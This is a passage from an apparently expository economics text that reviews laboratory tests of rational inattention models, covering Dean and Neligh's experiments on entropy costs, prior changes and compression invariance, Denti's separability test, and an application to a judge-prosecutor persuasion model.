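If the entropy cost fit behaviour, λ would be the same in all four rows of the third column, but it rises twelvefold. With λ fitted to the 5-point questions, subjects should have made about one mistake in 700,000 answers on the 95-point questions, but they got one in four wrong.

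If people have entropy costs with different values of λ, their average accuracy would respond less to rewards than any one person's, so averages can mislead. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each subject's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy responded significantly less than an entropy cost predicts, and in 8 it responded significantly more. Caplin and Dean had found the same weak response in an earlier experiment.

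Sims's original model, which fixes capacity, doesn't fit either, because it predicts the same accuracy at every reward. The subjects' behaviour lies between its predictions and those of the later model, which has a fixed cost per unit of information instead.

The more general theory, that people choose optimally under some cost of information, fits better. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of its conditions for 81% of subjects. These conditions are easy to meet in this experiment, because they require little more than that accuracy doesn't fall as the reward rises. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) give a reason for caution even about the general theory. They asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they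 had correctly understood their own attention costs.

### Two ways to slow the response

Dean and Neligh tried two changes to the entropy cost, each of which adds one parameter. The first raises mutual information to a power. The best-fitting power was 4.2, so each further nat adds more to the cost than the one before. The second replaces Shannon entropy with generalized entropy, a family of measures that includes it. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. The score was 379 for the original entropy cost, 55 for the power cost and 56 for generalized entropy.

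The power cost is an increasing convex function of mutual information, so the method for the Rényi cost works here too, even though the power cost isn't posterior separable. In any single problem, someone with this cost behaves as if she had an ordinary entropy cost with some multiplier λ. But λ rises with the amount she learns, so an economist who estimates it at one level of stakes can't use that estimate at another.

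Some evidence is more favourable to entropy. Dean and Neligh report that Ambuehl and colleagues tested two other predictions of the entropy model, about people deciding whether to take part in a transaction. The model predicts that people with higher information costs respond more strongly to incentives to take part and decide with worse information. The data strongly supported both predictions, but many other cost functions make them too.

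### Changing the prior

Models with uniformly posterior-separable costs predict that someone's prior affects only how often she reaches each of the two beliefs at which she stops learning, and that she learns nothing if her prior lies outside the range between them. The example of the judge who ordered her own tests illustrated this.

Dean and Neligh tested this on 54 subjects, who earned $10 for correctly distinguishing 47 red balls from 53. The prior probability of 47 red balls was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. They estimated each subject's stopping points from the answers at 50%. A subject who had stopped at 70%, for example, should have given the more likely answer every time when the prior was 75%.

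| Prior | Always gave the more likely answer: subjects who should have stopped looking | Always gave the more likely answer: subjects who should have kept looking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 0% |
| 75% | 27% | 7% |
| 85% | 29% | 13% |

The groups differ in the direction the theory predicts, but most of the subjects it predicts would stop looking still gave the less likely answer at least once. Dean and Neligh note that this result may understate the theory's success, because a subject who normally wouldn't look might do so when a screen is unusually easy.

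Subjects who kept looking should have reached the same posteriors as before. Only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference, at the 10% level. But these comparisons included only subjects whose stopping points were clearly above the new prior, which left 28 people at a prior of 60%, 10 at 75% and 8 at 85%. In an earlier version of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) included everyone whose estimated stopping point was above the prior. In this larger group, subjects who gave the less likely answer were right significantly less often at priors of 75% and 85% than at 50%. The prediction seems to be a decent approximation for small changes in the prior but a doubtful one for large changes.

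An experiment like this can barely show whether people's entropy cost is measured from their actual prior or from a fixed reference prior. Suppose a subject is right 75% of the time when the prior is 50:50. If her cost is measured from the actual prior, then at a prior of 0.6 she should still stop gathering information when her belief reaches 0.25 or 0.75. If it is measured from a uniform reference prior, she should stop at 0.24 or 0.74.

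### Telling similar states apart

To test compression invariance, Dean and Neligh asked 23 subjects to judge whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50. Each problem had between 8 and 20 possible numbers, all equally likely, and a correct answer always paid $10. An entropy cost predicts the same accuracy for every number, but accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50.

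The 2017 version includes a second task, in which 24 subjects saw a grid of letters. One letter appeared more often than the others, and the right answer depended on whether it came early or late in the alphabet. Compression invariance was a reasonable approximation in this task. Letters next to the cutoff don't look any more like the letters on the other side than letters further away do, so subjects had no reason to confuse them. Reading words in a report is probably more like this task than the one with the balls, but judging quantities from a chart may not be.

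Adding Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhoods fixes the problem in the ball experiment. Models with neighbourhoods best describe 73% of subjects, while ordinary entropy best describes 17%. The remaining subjects seem to have paid no attention. But neighbourhoods alone don't explain the weak response to rewards. When Dean and Neligh fitted the reward and similarity experiments together, ordinary entropy scored 1,689 and entropy with neighbourhoods scored 1,690. Generalized entropy with neighbourhoods fit better, with a score of 647. In the published article, Dean and Neligh (2023) likewise conclude that a good model needs both a more flexible response to incentives and states that differ in how hard they are to tell apart.

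### Testing separability itself

Costs based on generalized entropy are still uniformly posterior separable, and so are the neighbourhood-based costs. Denti provides a test that could reject any such cost, whatever measure of uncertainty it uses.

Denti tests whether a person's information cost is posterior separable, meaning that each posterior has its own cost. Suppose she has a fixed prior and faces several menus of options, and an economist estimates the posteriors she reaches for each. The economist then reassigns these posteriors among the menus, keeping each menu's average equal to the prior and each posterior's total frequency the same. If her cost is posterior separable, the reassignment doesn't change her total cost, so it can't raise her total payoff, because she had already chosen the best signal for each menu. If some reassignment would raise her payoff, her cost isn't posterior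 separable. Denti shows that checking all reassignments is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve easily, and proposes an index of how badly a set of choices fails the test. In his applications to experimental data, separability is convincing in some situations and not in others.

A stricter version tests uniform separability by also moving posteriors between problems with different priors. Denti finds one implication of uniform separability counterintuitive. Suppose someone learns the truth with certainty when she starts at 50:50. If the stakes rise even slightly, she must also learn it with certainty from every other prior, even if she is already almost sure. With an entropy cost, no one becomes completely certain, but similarly, someone who investigates until she is 99.9% sure when she starts at 50:50 must still investigate when she starts out 99% sure.

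Dean and Neligh's experiment on priors can't serve as this stricter test, because subjects had the same menu at every prior. For any single menu, some concave measure of uncertainty makes the cost of each posterior equal to its benefit. A person with that cost would be indifferent among all signals, so none of her choices could contradict the theory. Dean and Neligh avoid this problem in their own test by assuming that each problem has a single best signal, as it does under entropy.

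### From one person to a game

In all these laboratory tasks, one person decides alone. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* is a little closer to communication because it studies people who can buy information and also receive some for free. It finds that promising people free information later encourages them to buy more now. But no sender designs the free information to influence them, so the study doesn't test the predictions about persuasion.

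If a judge responded to stakes as weakly as the subjects did, an economist using the entropy cost would greatly overestimate how much more evidence the prosecutor has to provide when she has more at stake. When the judge can investigate for herself and the prosecutor can provide evidence for free, he gets convictions from a prior of 0.3 in a fraction 0.3/h of cases, where h is the belief at which she would stop investigating and convict. With an entropy cost fitted to the subjects' accuracy at 40 points, raising her stakes from 5 points to 95 would raise h from 0.53 to 0.89 and cut convictions from 57% to 34%. If h instead rose from 0.67 to 0.75, as the subjects' accuracy did, convictions would fall only from 45% to 40%. The last calculation assumes that her cost is still uniformly posterior separable, so that the prosecutor's best strategy has the same form.
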